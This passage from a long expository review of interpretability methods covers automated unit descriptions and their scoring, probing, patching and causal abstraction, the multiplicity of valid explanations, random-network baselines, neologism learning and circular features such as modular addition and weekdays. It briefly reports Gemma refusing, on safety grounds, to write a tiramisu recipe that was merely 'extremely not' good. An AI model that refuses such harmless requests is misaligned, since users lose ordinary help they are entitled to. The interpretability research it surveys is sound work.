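The average similarity of a unit's five descriptions then indicates how many meanings the unit has. For a latent that tracks time, all five descriptions mention time. An earlier study had labeled a neuron in the last layer of GPT-2 XL as possibly having one meaning, but its descriptions were as different as quantities and indefinite articles. In a study with seven participants and eight units, people's ratings mostly agreed with this measure.

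To test the descriptions, Kopf and colleagues had a model write ten texts for each one and compared the unit's activations on them with those on 1,000 random passages. The table gives the average AUROC:

| Descriptions | GPT-2 XL neurons | Llama 3.1 8B neurons | GPT-2 Small latents | Gemma 2 latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best rival method | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.62 |
| PRISM, average of five | 0.65 | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.43 |
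| PRISM, best of five | 0.85 | 0.71 | 0.57 | 0.54 |

Kopf and colleagues emphasise the bottom row, but picking the best of five gives PRISM an advantage that the single descriptions don't have. With ten texts per description, the best of five worthless descriptions of a neuron would average about 0.61. The neuron results are clearly above that, so PRISM finds at least one good description for many neurons. But a unit with five real patterns should have five good descriptions, and the average is a better test of that. In GPT-2 XL the average matches the best rival, so the extra descriptions don't seem to lower the score there. In the other three cases the average is below the best rival, and for latents it is no better than guessing.

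The test also favours narrow descriptions, as Oikarinen and colleagues found for scores based on generated inputs in general. If a unit responds to all pets, a description that mentions only dogs can still score well, because texts about dogs activate the unit and the test doesn't penalise leaving out cats. Splitting a unit's examples into clusters produces this kind of narrow description.

Kopf and colleagues conclude that neurons are easier to describe reliably than latents, whereas Paulo and colleagues found that latents score significantly higher than neurons. The two studies used different models and different tests. Paulo and colleagues' judge sorts real passages already known to activate or not activate the latent, while PRISM depends on whether ten newly written texts activate it. A latent that needs a very specific context may fail to activate on any of the ten, even if the description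 is roughly right.

### Names that leave out the effect

Almost all these descriptions concern what activates a unit, so a unit with a clear effect on the output can still score poorly. Paulo and colleagues found a latent that makes the model write words related to reputation but follows no simple pattern in its inputs, and its detection score was only about 0.6. More generally, latents with low fuzzing scores had slightly higher intervention scores. Researchers have to hold the strength of the intervention constant when computing these scores, because a strong enough intervention makes any model repeat itself, and repetition is easy to describe.

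A good description of the inputs that activate a neuron doesn't show what effect the neuron has. In OpenAI's example, a neuron that activates on full stops might signal that the next word needs a capital letter, or it might be counting sentences.

*Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (2025) adds methods that describe a unit by its effect on the output, and found that combining them with descriptions of the inputs worked best. *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering* (2026) describes latents without using example images. The researchers activate one latent in a vision-language model, give the model a blank image and ask what it sees. Larger language models gave better descriptions.

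### Expectations and how to control for them

People who look for a shared property in ten texts are likely to find one. Bolukbasi and colleagues showed two annotators sets of ten sentences without telling them whether each set was a unit's top examples or a random selection. Both annotators found a pattern in 14% of the random sets, and only one did in another 38%. Someone who hopes to find a deception feature, and knows that the examples all activate the same unit, is even more likely than these annotators to see a spurious pattern.

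Expectations also limit the choice of words. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (Dreyer, Berend and colleagues, 2025) labels image units with the closest match from a list prepared in advance, or leaves them unlabeled if nothing is close enough. If the list contains "dog" but not "fur", a fur detector may well be labeled "dog". A language model can write its own labels, but it still needs existing words, and the judge may interpret them differently. Huang and colleagues had to decide whether "years between 2000 and 2003" includes 2000 and 2003 before they could test that description.

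The simplest control is to test a description on text that wasn't used to write it, preferably from another source. For neuron 221, a description based on Quora would have failed a test on novels. But random held-out text is a weak test of breadth, because it rarely contains anything similar to the concept. Testing "days of the week" requires sentences about Thursdays, and testing "starts with S", the name for latent 6510, requires the word "short". Paulo and colleagues suggest finding such close non-examples among the texts that activate latents with similar directions. Earlier work had shown that many descriptions don't distinguish a latent from these neighbours.

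Comparing units with random directions shows how much of their apparent meaning comes from the data and the reader. In the BERT study, both annotators found patterns in the top sentences for 82% of random directions, compared with 80% of neurons. These "neurons" were entries of BERT's final vector, which probably aren't special in the way MLP neurons are, so the result is weak evidence about MLP neurons. Still, it shows that a clear pattern in a direction's top ten sentences is no evidence that the network uses that direction.

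The judge needs a control as well. In *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, Chen (2026) replaced the judge with rules that ignore both the description and the words of the passage. On 1,001 fuzzing tests from the public database Neuronpedia, a rule that only counted marked tokens reached a balanced accuracy of 0.969, compared with 0.838 for the language-model judges. Counting worked because the software had marked an average of 3.6 tokens in non-activating passages and 1.9 in activating ones. This rule required knowing how many tokens the software marks in a non-activating passage, but a rule that didn't require this still beat the judges on 500 new latents, by 0.902 to 0.844. The judges probably weren't using the difference in marks, since evening it out hardly changed the score of the one judge that Chen could rerun. The result therefore doesn't overturn published rankings of latents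 or dictionaries, but a high fuzzing score on these tests isn't, by itself, evidence that the description is right.

Giving the judge a rival description provides better evidence. On passages without such clues, a commercial model called Jev had a simulation score of 0.331 with the real descriptions and 0.013 when Chen swapped them between latents, so the real descriptions did contain information. But a description borrowed from another latent is an easy rival. A harder test uses a rival that fits the same examples almost as well, and only passages where the two descriptions disagree can distinguish them. For "dog" and "pet", those are passages about cats and other pets, and a test without any would give both descriptions the same score.

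## Testing by intervention, and why several explanations can pass

A description can predict a unit's activations perfectly even if the rest of the network makes no use of that unit. A network small enough to check by hand illustrates the difference. It has two inputs, a and b, which are each 0 or 1, and it outputs 1 if exactly one of them is 1. This is the exclusive-or function (XOR). Each neuron is 1 if its condition holds and 0 otherwise:

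- First layer: p requires a + b ≥ 1, q requires a + b ≥ 2, and t requires a ≥ 1.
- Second layer: r requires p − q + t ≥ 2, and s requires p − q − t ≥ 1.
- Output: y requires r + s ≥ 1.

| a | b | p | q | t | r | s | y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Neuron t is an exact copy of a, so anyone who reads t can recover a. But changing t never changes the output, because it only affects which of r and s fires, and both lead to the same output.

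### Probes, control tasks and erasure

To find out whether activations contain particular information, researchers usually train a probe, a small classifier, on the activations for labelled inputs and test it on inputs it hasn't seen. A probe that predicts *a* from neuron *t* would score 100%, although *t* never affects the answer.

A probe can also score well by learning the task itself. A powerful probe might learn from its training data that "cat" is a noun, even if the network only stores which word is present. John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed control tasks in 2019 to measure this. These tasks give each word a random label that stays the same wherever the word occurs, so a probe can only succeed by memorising each word's label. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. If a probe gets 97% of real parts of speech right and 93%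 of the random labels, its selectivity is only 4 points, and the 97% is weak evidence that the network represents parts of speech.

Even when a probe has high selectivity, it doesn't show that the model uses the concept. In 2021, Yanai Elazar and colleagues introduced amnesic probing, which removes the directions that a linear probe relies on until no linear probe can recover the concept, and then measures how much worse the model's predictions become. They found that a probe's accuracy was a poor predictor of this decline.

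Erasure can mislead too, because several units may carry the same information. In the XOR network, setting t to 0 for every input leaves all four answers correct. But p and q also carry some information about a, since a must be 1 whenever q fires. Someone who erased all information about a from the first layer would ruin the answers and might wrongly attribute the errors to the loss of t.

### Ablation and activation patching

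Ablation tests a unit by replacing its activation with a fixed value, usually zero or the unit's average. Setting q to 0 makes the XOR network output 1 when both inputs are 1, so the network depends on q for that case. An ablation that has no effect is harder to interpret, because other parts of the network may be compensating. Thomas McGrath and colleagues found in 2023 that later parts of a language model often did this when an earlier part was removed, which they called the hydra effect.

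Activation patching replaces an activation with one from another input instead of a fixed value. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, illustrate it with landmarks:

1. Run the model on "The Eiffel Tower is in" and store the activation of one component.
2. Run it on "The Colosseum is in", but insert the stored activation.
3. Check whether the model now answers "Paris" instead of "Rome".

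If patching a component between prompts about two landmarks changes the model's answer, the component matters for that answer. But the landmarks differ in name, city, country and age, so the patch doesn't show which of these the component carries. Asking when the Colosseum was built would help, because the same patch shouldn't change the answer to that question if the component carries only the city.

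### Causal abstraction

Researchers can use patching to test an entire explanation if they first work out what each patch should do. This is usually called an interchange intervention. For example, one explanation of the XOR network is that it computes "a or b, but not both" using two intermediate variables, P ("a or b") in neuron p and Q ("a and b") in neuron q. This algorithm outputs 1 if P is 1 and Q is 0.

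The test of Q uses (1, 1) as the base input and (0, 0) as the source. In the algorithm, Q is 0 for the source. Setting Q to 0 in the base run gives P = 1, so the algorithm predicts an output of 1. In the network, copying q from the source gives p = 1, q = 0 and t = 1. Neuron r fires and the output is 1, as predicted.

Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of such tests in which the network and the algorithm give the same output. With four bases, four sources and two variables, there are 32 ways to swap one variable, and the network passes all 32. An explanation that placed Q in neuron t would have failed, because copying t from (0, 0) into (1, 1) leaves the output at 0, while the algorithm gives 1. A probe might have missed the mistake, because t matches "a and b" on three of the four inputs.

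An algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if some map translates the network's states into the algorithm's, and corresponding interventions on the two lead to corresponding results. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that this match between results doesn't specify where the network represents each variable. A stricter version, constructive causal abstraction, also assigns each variable a non-overlapping block of the network. In the example, p and q are the blocks for P and Q, and t, r and s belong to neither.

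According to *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023), this framework also covers ablation, concept erasure, steering and sparse autoencoders. Researchers can therefore compare these very different methods by the algorithm each one assumes and the interventions it uses.

### The subspace illusion

If a concept lies along a direction and not in a single neuron, researchers can patch just that direction. For a unit vector v, patching from input x′ into input x gives

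h(x) + (v·h(x′) − v·h(x)) v

Distributed alignment search (DAS) trains a direction v so that these patches change the output as an algorithm predicts. Makelov and colleagues showed that this can succeed even when the network doesn't normally use that direction.

Their simplest example is a network that copies its input x. Its three hidden neurons have values h(x) = (x, 0, x), and its output is 0·h₁ + 2·h₂ + 1·h₃. Only h₃ carries x to the output. The first neuron is disconnected because its output weight is zero, and the second is dormant because its value is always zero.

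Patching from x′ = 5 into x = 1 along v = (1, 1, 0)/√2 adds (2, 2, 0) to (1, 0, 1), which gives (3, 2, 1) and an output of 2·2 + 1 = 5. The output changes as it would if v stored the input, although neither neuron in v contributes to the output in normal use. The disconnected neuron's value differs between the two inputs, and the patch uses this difference to activate the dormant neuron, which can affect the output.

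Makelov and colleagues found similar directions in GPT-2. In one task, the model should complete a sentence such as "Anna and Ben went out, and Ben gave a book to" with "Anna". Using DAS, they found a direction in an MLP layer that seemed to store the order of the names, although according to earlier work that layer contributed almost nothing to the task. They also found a direction in the residual stream that did carry this information, and confirmed its role with further experiments.

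Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object to the word "illusion". Makelov and colleagues' test removes the part of a direction that cannot affect the output and checks whether patching still works. When Wu and colleagues applied this test to h₃, the neuron that really carries the input, only 20% of the patch's effect remained, compared with 40% for the suspect direction v. Rescaling the remaining part to length 1 restores the full effect for both directions, so the test doesn't single out v in this example with or without rescaling.

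Setting components to zero shows which ones the network normally uses. Zeroing h₁ and h₂ leaves the output unchanged, while zeroing h₃ removes it. So v can control the output, but the network doesn't normally use it to carry the input. Checking whether the patched state could occur naturally doesn't distinguish the two, because no input produces either (3, 2, 1), the result of patching v, or (1, 0, 5), the result of patching h₃ alone.

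The evidence from GPT-2 is less clear. Wu and colleagues note that the suspect MLP directions had an IIA of at most 4.2%, in a model that performs the task correctly 91.6% of the time. They consider this a failure to find any relevant structure. Makelov and colleagues had relied on how far the patch shifted the relative scores of the two names, and a patch can shift those scores without changing which name the model outputs.

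### Two explanations of the same XOR network

Even a perfect IIA doesn't rule out other explanations. The XOR network also fits an explanation with intermediate variables R ("a without b") in neuron r and S ("b without a") in neuron s, where the output is 1 if either variable is 1. The network passes all 32 swaps for this explanation too. Both explanations give the same output table but use different concepts. When both inputs are 1, both concepts in the first explanation are present, while neither concept in the second is.

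The test can rule out an explanation for some networks. If a network had only p and q and computed the output directly from them, the explanation "a without b, or b without a" would fail, because (0, 1) and (1, 0) would produce identical activations. In the larger network, the two explanations describe different layers, and a full account would include both. But a researcher who tested only one would see a perfect score and no sign that the account was incomplete.

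Even when the network is fully trained and every activation is visible, the intervention test doesn't determine which concepts belong in the explanation. This ambiguity differs from that of reasoning shortcuts, where training labels leave open which concepts a network will learn.

### How many explanations pass

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) counted the explanations that pass in networks small enough to search extensively. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, then searched it in two ways.

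The circuit-first search looked for parts of the network that compute XOR by themselves. It found 85, with a total of 45,543 consistent ways to read their neurons as logic gates, or an average of 535.8 per circuit. The algorithm-first search started with two candidate algorithms and looked for places in the network where either had an IIA of 100%. It found 159, including some for each algorithm. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) makes the more general point that even a fixed algorithm can have several valid alignments with a network.

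The number of explanations grew quickly with the size of the network. These are the medians over many trained networks:

| Neurons per hidden layer | Circuit-first explanations | Algorithm-first explanations |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 38 | 8 |
| 5 | 910,000 | 3,700 |

Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one valid algorithm-first explanation, and none had exactly one circuit-first explanation. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of valid explanations, but only up to four gates. In a larger network that told handwritten 0s from 1s, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

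These counts are strong evidence that the usual criteria don't guarantee a unique explanation, but they probably overstate the disagreement. Méloux and colleagues count two explanations as incompatible if they use different algorithms or place the same algorithm in different parts of the network. This definition makes the two accounts of the XOR network above incompatible, even though they describe successive stages of one computation. Logic gates on two inputs are also far simpler than language. No one knows whether the problem shrinks in large models, and Méloux and colleagues argue that anyone who expects it to should explain why.

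Choosing the smallest explanation doesn't always narrow the candidates to one. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives the example of a network that copies its input X into two neurons, A and B, and outputs 1 if either is 1. If a researcher ablates everything outside a candidate circuit, A alone reproduces the output, and so does B alone. These two circuits are equally small, but further interventions can rule both out. Setting A to 1 while X is 0 makes the network output 1, whereas the circuit containing only B would output 0. Setting B to 1 rules out the circuit containing only A in the same way, which leaves the circuit with both.

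Adding interventions can never increase the number of explanations that fit exactly. But in a large network, nobody knows in advance which interventions will tell those explanations apart.

### Maps flexible enough to fit anything

The number of explanations also depends on how freely researchers may translate activations into an algorithm's variables. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, considered invertible maps of any complexity. A map turns a layer's activations into new coordinates, the researcher swaps some of these coordinates between inputs, and the inverse map turns the result back into activations. Sutter and colleagues proved that some such map gives a perfect match between any algorithm for a task and any network that meets five conditions:

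- The possible inputs are countable, as texts and digital images are.
- No layer gives two different inputs the same activations.
- For every possible output, each layer has some activation that leads to it.
- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to hold the algorithm's variables.
- The network solves the task.

The proof relies on every input having its own activations, so that the activations identify the input. A sufficiently complicated map can therefore assign each input whatever value the algorithm would compute for it. After a swap, the inverse map only has to return some activation that produces the output the algorithm predicts, and the third condition ensures that one exists. The map itself then carries out the algorithm's computation, so the match is no evidence of how the network computes its answers.

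The second condition is the most restrictive. The XOR network violates it because its second layer has r = s = 0 for both inputs (0, 0) and (1, 1). Sutter and colleagues prove that, ignoring rounding, randomly initialised transformers almost always satisfy the condition.

Their experiments went beyond the theorem by including networks that can't do the task. They used the same kind of name task as Makelov and colleagues, with Pythia language models of 31 to 410 million parameters. A non-linear map reached an IIA of 100% on models with random weights. It could also align the algorithm with the two smallest trained models, which had not learned the task.

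Restricting the maps to linear ones avoids the theorem and gives more plausible results. In the 410-million-parameter model, a linear map came close to a perfect match only after full training, and its IIA rose roughly in step with the model's ability. But linear maps are informative only if the network stores the relevant variables linearly, which is part of what researchers want to find out. Sutter and colleagues concede that they can't formally justify preferring linear maps. A linear map's IIA was also sometimes higher than the model's accuracy.

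*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reported no known case of a pretrained large language model storing a causal variable non-linearly, although small recurrent networks do. Hewitt's later steering experiments make linearity a less safe default, since the same vector had different effects at different lengths. Linearity also doesn't guarantee a unique explanation. Both explanations of the XOR network pass the intervention test even when each variable is mapped to a single neuron, the most restrictive kind of map.

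Testing on unfamiliar inputs helps guard against overly flexible maps. The theorem guarantees that a map exists, but not that anyone can learn it from limited data or that it will work on new examples. When Sutter and colleagues trained a map on one set of names and tested it on another, its IIA was low. A map that captured how the model handles names in general should have worked on both sets.

### Random networks as a baseline

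A network with random weights has learned nothing, so if a method finds a convincing explanation in such a network, finding the same explanation in a trained network is weak evidence of learning. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its title from a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner. A standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond to the people's emotions, because it made a huge number of comparisons without correcting for chance.

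In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models of up to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies with random weights. They had a language model describe 100 latents from each autoencoder and scored the descriptions by fuzzing. For the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped. The scores fell to about chance only when the researchers gave each token a new random vector every time it occurred. In smaller models, the trained versions scored higher than the random ones.

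Descriptions of random models' latents can be accurate. A random transformer still gives different words different activations, so an autoencoder can learn a latent for one word, and "activates on this word" describes that latent correctly. Heap and colleagues found that latents from random models tend to respond to only one or a few tokens. In trained models, latents in later layers respond to a wider range of tokens, which suggests more abstract concepts. Fuzzing scores don't reflect this difference because they measure how well a description fits, not whether training produced what it describes.

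Korznikov and colleagues' baselines randomise the autoencoder but leave the language model intact, so they test another part of the process. Their results cast doubt on whether good scores require well-learned latents, and Heap and colleagues' results on whether they require a trained language model.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* turns random networks into a statistical test. Researchers run the same analysis on B randomised copies of the network and calculate

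p = (1 + number of random copies that score at least as well) / (B + 1)

With 20 copies the smallest possible p is 0.048, so even a modest number can give a result below the usual threshold of 0.05. The experiments used 100 copies to test probes on BERT and Pythia-160M:

| What the probe predicts | Compared with guessing | Compared with random copies |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film reviews (BERT) | Every layer does better | No layer does significantly better |
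| Parts of speech (BERT) | Every layer does better | Only the middle layers do better |
| Location of places (Pythia-160M) | Every layer does better | The final layers do better |

BERT may still represent sentiment despite the sentiment result. Words such as "awful" already reveal much of a review's sentiment, and random layers pass some of that information on, so the probe doesn't isolate what BERT has learned. For places, the researchers kept Pythia's trained word vectors and randomised only the later layers. The word vectors alone explained about 45% of the variation in location. Random layers reduced this to about 38%, while the trained layers increased it slightly.

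The broader proposal is to treat an explanation as a statistical estimate. Researchers would state which questions the explanation should answer, which kinds of explanation they allow, and how they measure error. The risk of an explanation e is then

L(e) = the average error between the network's answers and e's answers

For interchange interventions, if a wrong output counts as an error of 1 and a correct one as 0, the risk is 1 − IIA. Because researchers estimate this risk from a limited sample, they should report the uncertainty. If several explanations have equally low risk, they should report all of them, not just the one their method happened to find.

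This is a good standard for publishing results, but it doesn't determine which questions to ask. A researcher could still choose questions that favour a preferred explanation, as long as the choice is public. Beating a fully random network is also a weak test. Randomising a single block, shuffling the labels or using a partly trained model can test more specific claims about what training has added.

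### Whether an explanation has to be unique

*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) argues that each network has one true explanation of its behaviour, consisting of its internal computations over its learned representations. An explanation is faithful if its intermediate states match the network's at every layer, not just if its outputs match. By this standard, each account of the XOR network is incomplete, and one that covers both layers is better. The requirement would eliminate many partial explanations. But researchers still have to decide what counts as a match, and Sutter and colleagues' results show that whether an explanation matches depends heavily on which maps researchers allow.

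Méloux and colleagues consider a more pragmatic view, in which an explanation only has to predict or control behaviour. Similarly, the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics describe the world differently but make the same predictions, and physicists use whichever is more convenient.

For many purposes, this is enough. Both accounts predict the XOR network's four answers. An engineer who wants the network to stop responding when only a is 1 would prefer the account that mentions "a without b", because it identifies r as the neuron to switch off. If switching it off works and doesn't damage anything else, it doesn't matter to her that another explanation also passes.

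A claim about which concepts a network uses needs stronger evidence, because the explanations that pass may disagree about those concepts. An explanation that predicts well on familiar inputs may also fail on others. When a = 2 and b = 0, both accounts predict that the XOR network will output 1, since a is present and b is not, but it outputs 0. Neuron q fires because the sum has reached 2, so the name "a and b" was wrong even though it fit all four original inputs and passed every swap between them.

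## Concepts for which people have no word

Neuron q's wrong name is easy to correct because people already have words for what the neuron tracks. But a concept can also be coherent and useful to the network without matching any human category. Examples of such a concept may seem to have nothing in common, which makes the concept hard to distinguish from an arbitrary mixture. Unlike an arbitrary mixture, it follows a rule that predicts new cases, even if nobody has worked out the rule yet.

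### The argument for new vocabulary

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, argue that people need new words for such concepts because people and machines divide up the world differently, even where they seem to agree. In 2017, for example, OpenAI described a "sentiment neuron" whose activation correlated fairly well with the sentiment of a text. Hewitt and colleagues would call its concept sentiment_M, where M stands for "machine", to remind readers that it probably differs from human sentiment in ways nobody has yet studied.

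One objection to coining new words is that a long enough description in existing words would work just as well. Hewitt and colleagues accept that such a description may always be possible, but compare using it to explaining what a house is every time one mentions a house. A short word is also easier to combine with others, as in "houseboat". These are good reasons to want a label, but a label alone doesn't explain the concept. Hewitt and colleagues acknowledge that people can refer to a concept before they understand it. The main benefit for interpretability may be that people won't assume they already know what an unfamiliar word means.

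### Teaching a model a new word

A language model stores a vector, the embedding, for each token in its vocabulary. To add a word for a concept, researchers create one new embedding and freeze the rest of the model. They put the word into prompts, such as "Give me a ___ answer", and pair a response that shows the concept with one that doesn't. Training adjusts the new embedding until the response that shows the concept becomes more likely. The model behaves exactly as before when the word is absent.

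Hewitt and colleagues tried this with Gemma, an open model from Google. Two of their words conveyed human concepts to the model. The first made it follow length limits more often, and the second made its answers more varied. When asked to guess a number from 1 to 9, Gemma nearly always chose 5 or 7, so 100 guesses had only about a 20% chance of including a randomly chosen target. The second word raised that chance considerably.

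The researchers meant a third word to convey a concept from the model to people, and trained it on responses that Gemma itself had scored highly. Responses requested as "extremely" good in this sense scored 3.8 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.2 for "extremely not" good ones. When asked for a tiramisu recipe that was "extremely not" good, Gemma refused on safety grounds, which fits the low scores it often gave to refusals. The difference in scores is small, though, and the word captures how Gemma rates responses, which may not be what guides how it writes them.

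Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, then asked a newer Gemma model what its new words meant. A second model condensed the answers into a description, and the researchers put this description into the prompt in place of the word. The table shows how much of the gap between Gemma's usual responses and the training examples each version closed:

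| Concept | New word | Description | Best one-word synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-sentence answers | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 24% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Average of all seven concepts | 92% | 83% | 39% |

The descriptions often worked, but a description can have the right effect without the right meaning. The description for wrong answers was an instruction to reply with a random word or a string of characters. This produces wrong answers, but it is a different concept from being wrong.

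Some synonyms affected the models' responses but made no sense to people. Gemma gave "lack" as a synonym for the word that produced single-sentence answers. Asking for "a lack answer" cut Gemma's average response from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The same request cut the median response of Gemini 2.5 Flash, a larger Google model, from 37 sentences to 4.

Most of the concepts in these experiments had a human definition from the start. The closest to an exception was "more probable according to a stronger Gemini model", which a person can't judge by reading. The new word produced such responses 67% of the time, compared with 28% when the prompt contained five examples instead. This control is impressive, but the word comes from examples of behaviour, not from a unit inside the network. Like the suspect directions that Makelov and colleagues found, its embedding could change the output without matching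 anything the model normally uses.

### Chess concepts from AlphaZero

Better evidence that people can learn a machine's concepts comes from AlphaZero, a chess program that learned by playing against itself and never saw a human game. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, started from the program's plans instead of a list of known ideas. AlphaZero chooses a move by searching through possible continuations. For each position, the researchers compared the continuation it preferred with worse ones and looked for a sparse vector v that satisfied

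v·z⁺ₜ ≥ v·z⁻ₜ at every step t

Here z⁺ₜ and z⁻ₜ are the network's activations after t moves of the preferred continuation and the worse one, respectively. The vector therefore represents something the preferred plan has more of at every step. For plans that avoid something, the inequality is reversed.

The study's preprint, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), reports a test of the method on concepts with known labels. The inequalities held for 99% of new cases when the concept was the presence of a particular piece, and for about 75% when the concept came from the evaluation terms of Stockfish, another chess engine.

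Most of the unlabelled vectors were useless, so the researchers filtered them in three ways:

- **Complexity:** They used only positions where two late versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move.
- **Teachability:** They trained an earlier version of AlphaZero, which rarely chose the right moves in positions that exemplify the concept, on some of those positions and tested it on others. A concept passed if this helped more than training on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This step removed 97.6% of the candidates.
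- **Novelty:** They tried to rebuild each vector from patterns of activation in human games and from patterns in AlphaZero's games. They kept it only if AlphaZero's games always gave the better fit, which removed 27.1% of the rest.

Fewer than 2% of candidates passed both of the last two filters. Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried to solve puzzles based on the surviving concepts. They studied AlphaZero's solutions and then solved new puzzles based on the same concepts, without ever being told what the concepts were.

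| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| Total | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

Performance improved on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on 3 and fell on 2. In one puzzle, AlphaZero moved its queen back to regroup on the other side of the board instead of following the obvious plan of attacking the black king. The researchers describe the concept as roughly a manoeuvre that spans the board, and warn that any such label oversimplifies it.

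All four grandmasters improved, but it isn't clear what they learned. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that studying the solutions may only have prompted them to look for counterintuitive moves. The experiments on earlier versions of AlphaZero controlled for this by training them on random positions, but the grandmaster study had no such control. The concepts may also be new combinations of familiar ideas. The study is therefore good evidence that experts can learn from AlphaZero's plans, but weaker evidence that they acquired these particular concepts.

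### Addition by rotation

Other concepts seem alien because of how the network stores them. In the best-understood example, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small transformer to add two numbers modulo 113, that is, to find the remainder after dividing their sum by 113 (*Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*). The network learned to do this by rotation.

A clock face shows the principle for addition modulo 12. Each hour is 30°, so 9 is at 270° and 5 is at 150°. Together they make 420°, which is the same position as 60°, or 2 o'clock. The network does this with coordinates. If w is the angle for one unit (30° on the clock), the calculation has three steps:

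1. The embedding turns a into cos(wa) and sin(wa), and b into cos(wb) and sin(wb).
2. The attention and MLP layers combine them:
 cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)
 sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)
3. The output weights give each possible answer c the score
 cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) sin(wc)

For 9 and 5, the second step gives (0.5, 0.87), the coordinates of 60°. In the third step, the answer, 2, gets a score of 1; its neighbours, 1 and 3, get 0.87; and 8, on the opposite side, gets −1.

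With 113 numbers, a single circle gives some wrong answers almost the same score as the right one. The network therefore uses five circles, on which adding 1 is a turn of 14, 35, 41, 42 or 52 parts in 113 of a full circle. On the first, an answer that is 8 too high scores 0.998, compared with 1 for the right answer, because 8 × 14 = 112 parts is nearly a full turn. If all five circles count equally, that wrong answer scores only 1.4 in total, while the right one scores 5.

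Nanda and colleagues confirmed this account by intervening on the network. Removing the five frequencies reduced the network's performance to chance, while removing all the others slightly improved it. A weighted sum of the five cosines also explained 95% of the variation in the network's scores.

No everyday word describes what these units track. On the circle with 42 parts, the cosine is highest for the numbers 0, 35, 43, 70 and 78. A short formula gives the unit's value for all 113 numbers, but someone who looked only at these top examples would probably conclude that the unit was an arbitrary mixture.

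### Days of the week on a circle

Large language models also arrange some concepts in circles. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) grouped similar sparse autoencoder directions and found the days of the week in calendar order around a circle in both GPT-2 and Mistral 7B. They treat such a circle as a single two-dimensional feature. They call a feature irreducible if no rotation or shift can split it into independent parts or into parts that are never active together. A circle is irreducible because one coordinate always limits what the other can be.

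Naming a single direction can therefore be misleading. If the days are evenly spaced around a circle, the value along a direction pointing at Monday is 1 for Monday and 0.62 for Sunday and Tuesday. The strongest examples would all suggest the name "Monday", but the direction gives only one of the two coordinates needed to locate a day on the circle.

Engels and colleagues also showed that the circle affects the model's answers to prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". In early layers, moving the activation to another day's position on the circle changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole layer. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) found that Llama-3.1-8B answers calendar questions by adding numbers rather than by rotating around a circle. To find the month six months after August, the model computes 6 + 8 = 14 and then converts 14 to February. When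 the researchers copied the relevant activations from a month question into an ordinary sum, the model usually output the number they expected, such as 14 (or sometimes 114), and never a month.

The addition itself relies on 28 neurons and on circles with periods such as 2, 5 and 10, which suit decimal numbers rather than a 12-month year. The model does not add on the easily readable calendar circle. The two findings are compatible if the calendar circle stores which day or month the question mentions and later layers convert it to a number.

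The gaps between the days are also easy to misinterpret. Engels and colleagues found that "very early" moved a day's activation towards the previous day and "very late" towards the next, as if the circle represented continuous time. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, reproduced these shifts in Llama-3.1-8B, but clock times moved the activation by at most about 6°, while neighbouring days are 44° to 60° apart. Phrases such as "very rainy" caused shifts of similar size. Moving an activation halfway to the next day changed the model's predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours, while an equal move in another direction changed it by one to two hours.

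Gupta and colleagues conclude that the model has seven separate states arranged in a circle. This is convincing for weekdays, but weekdays are discrete, so the result may not apply to a continuous concept such as colour.

### Do capable learners converge on the same concepts?

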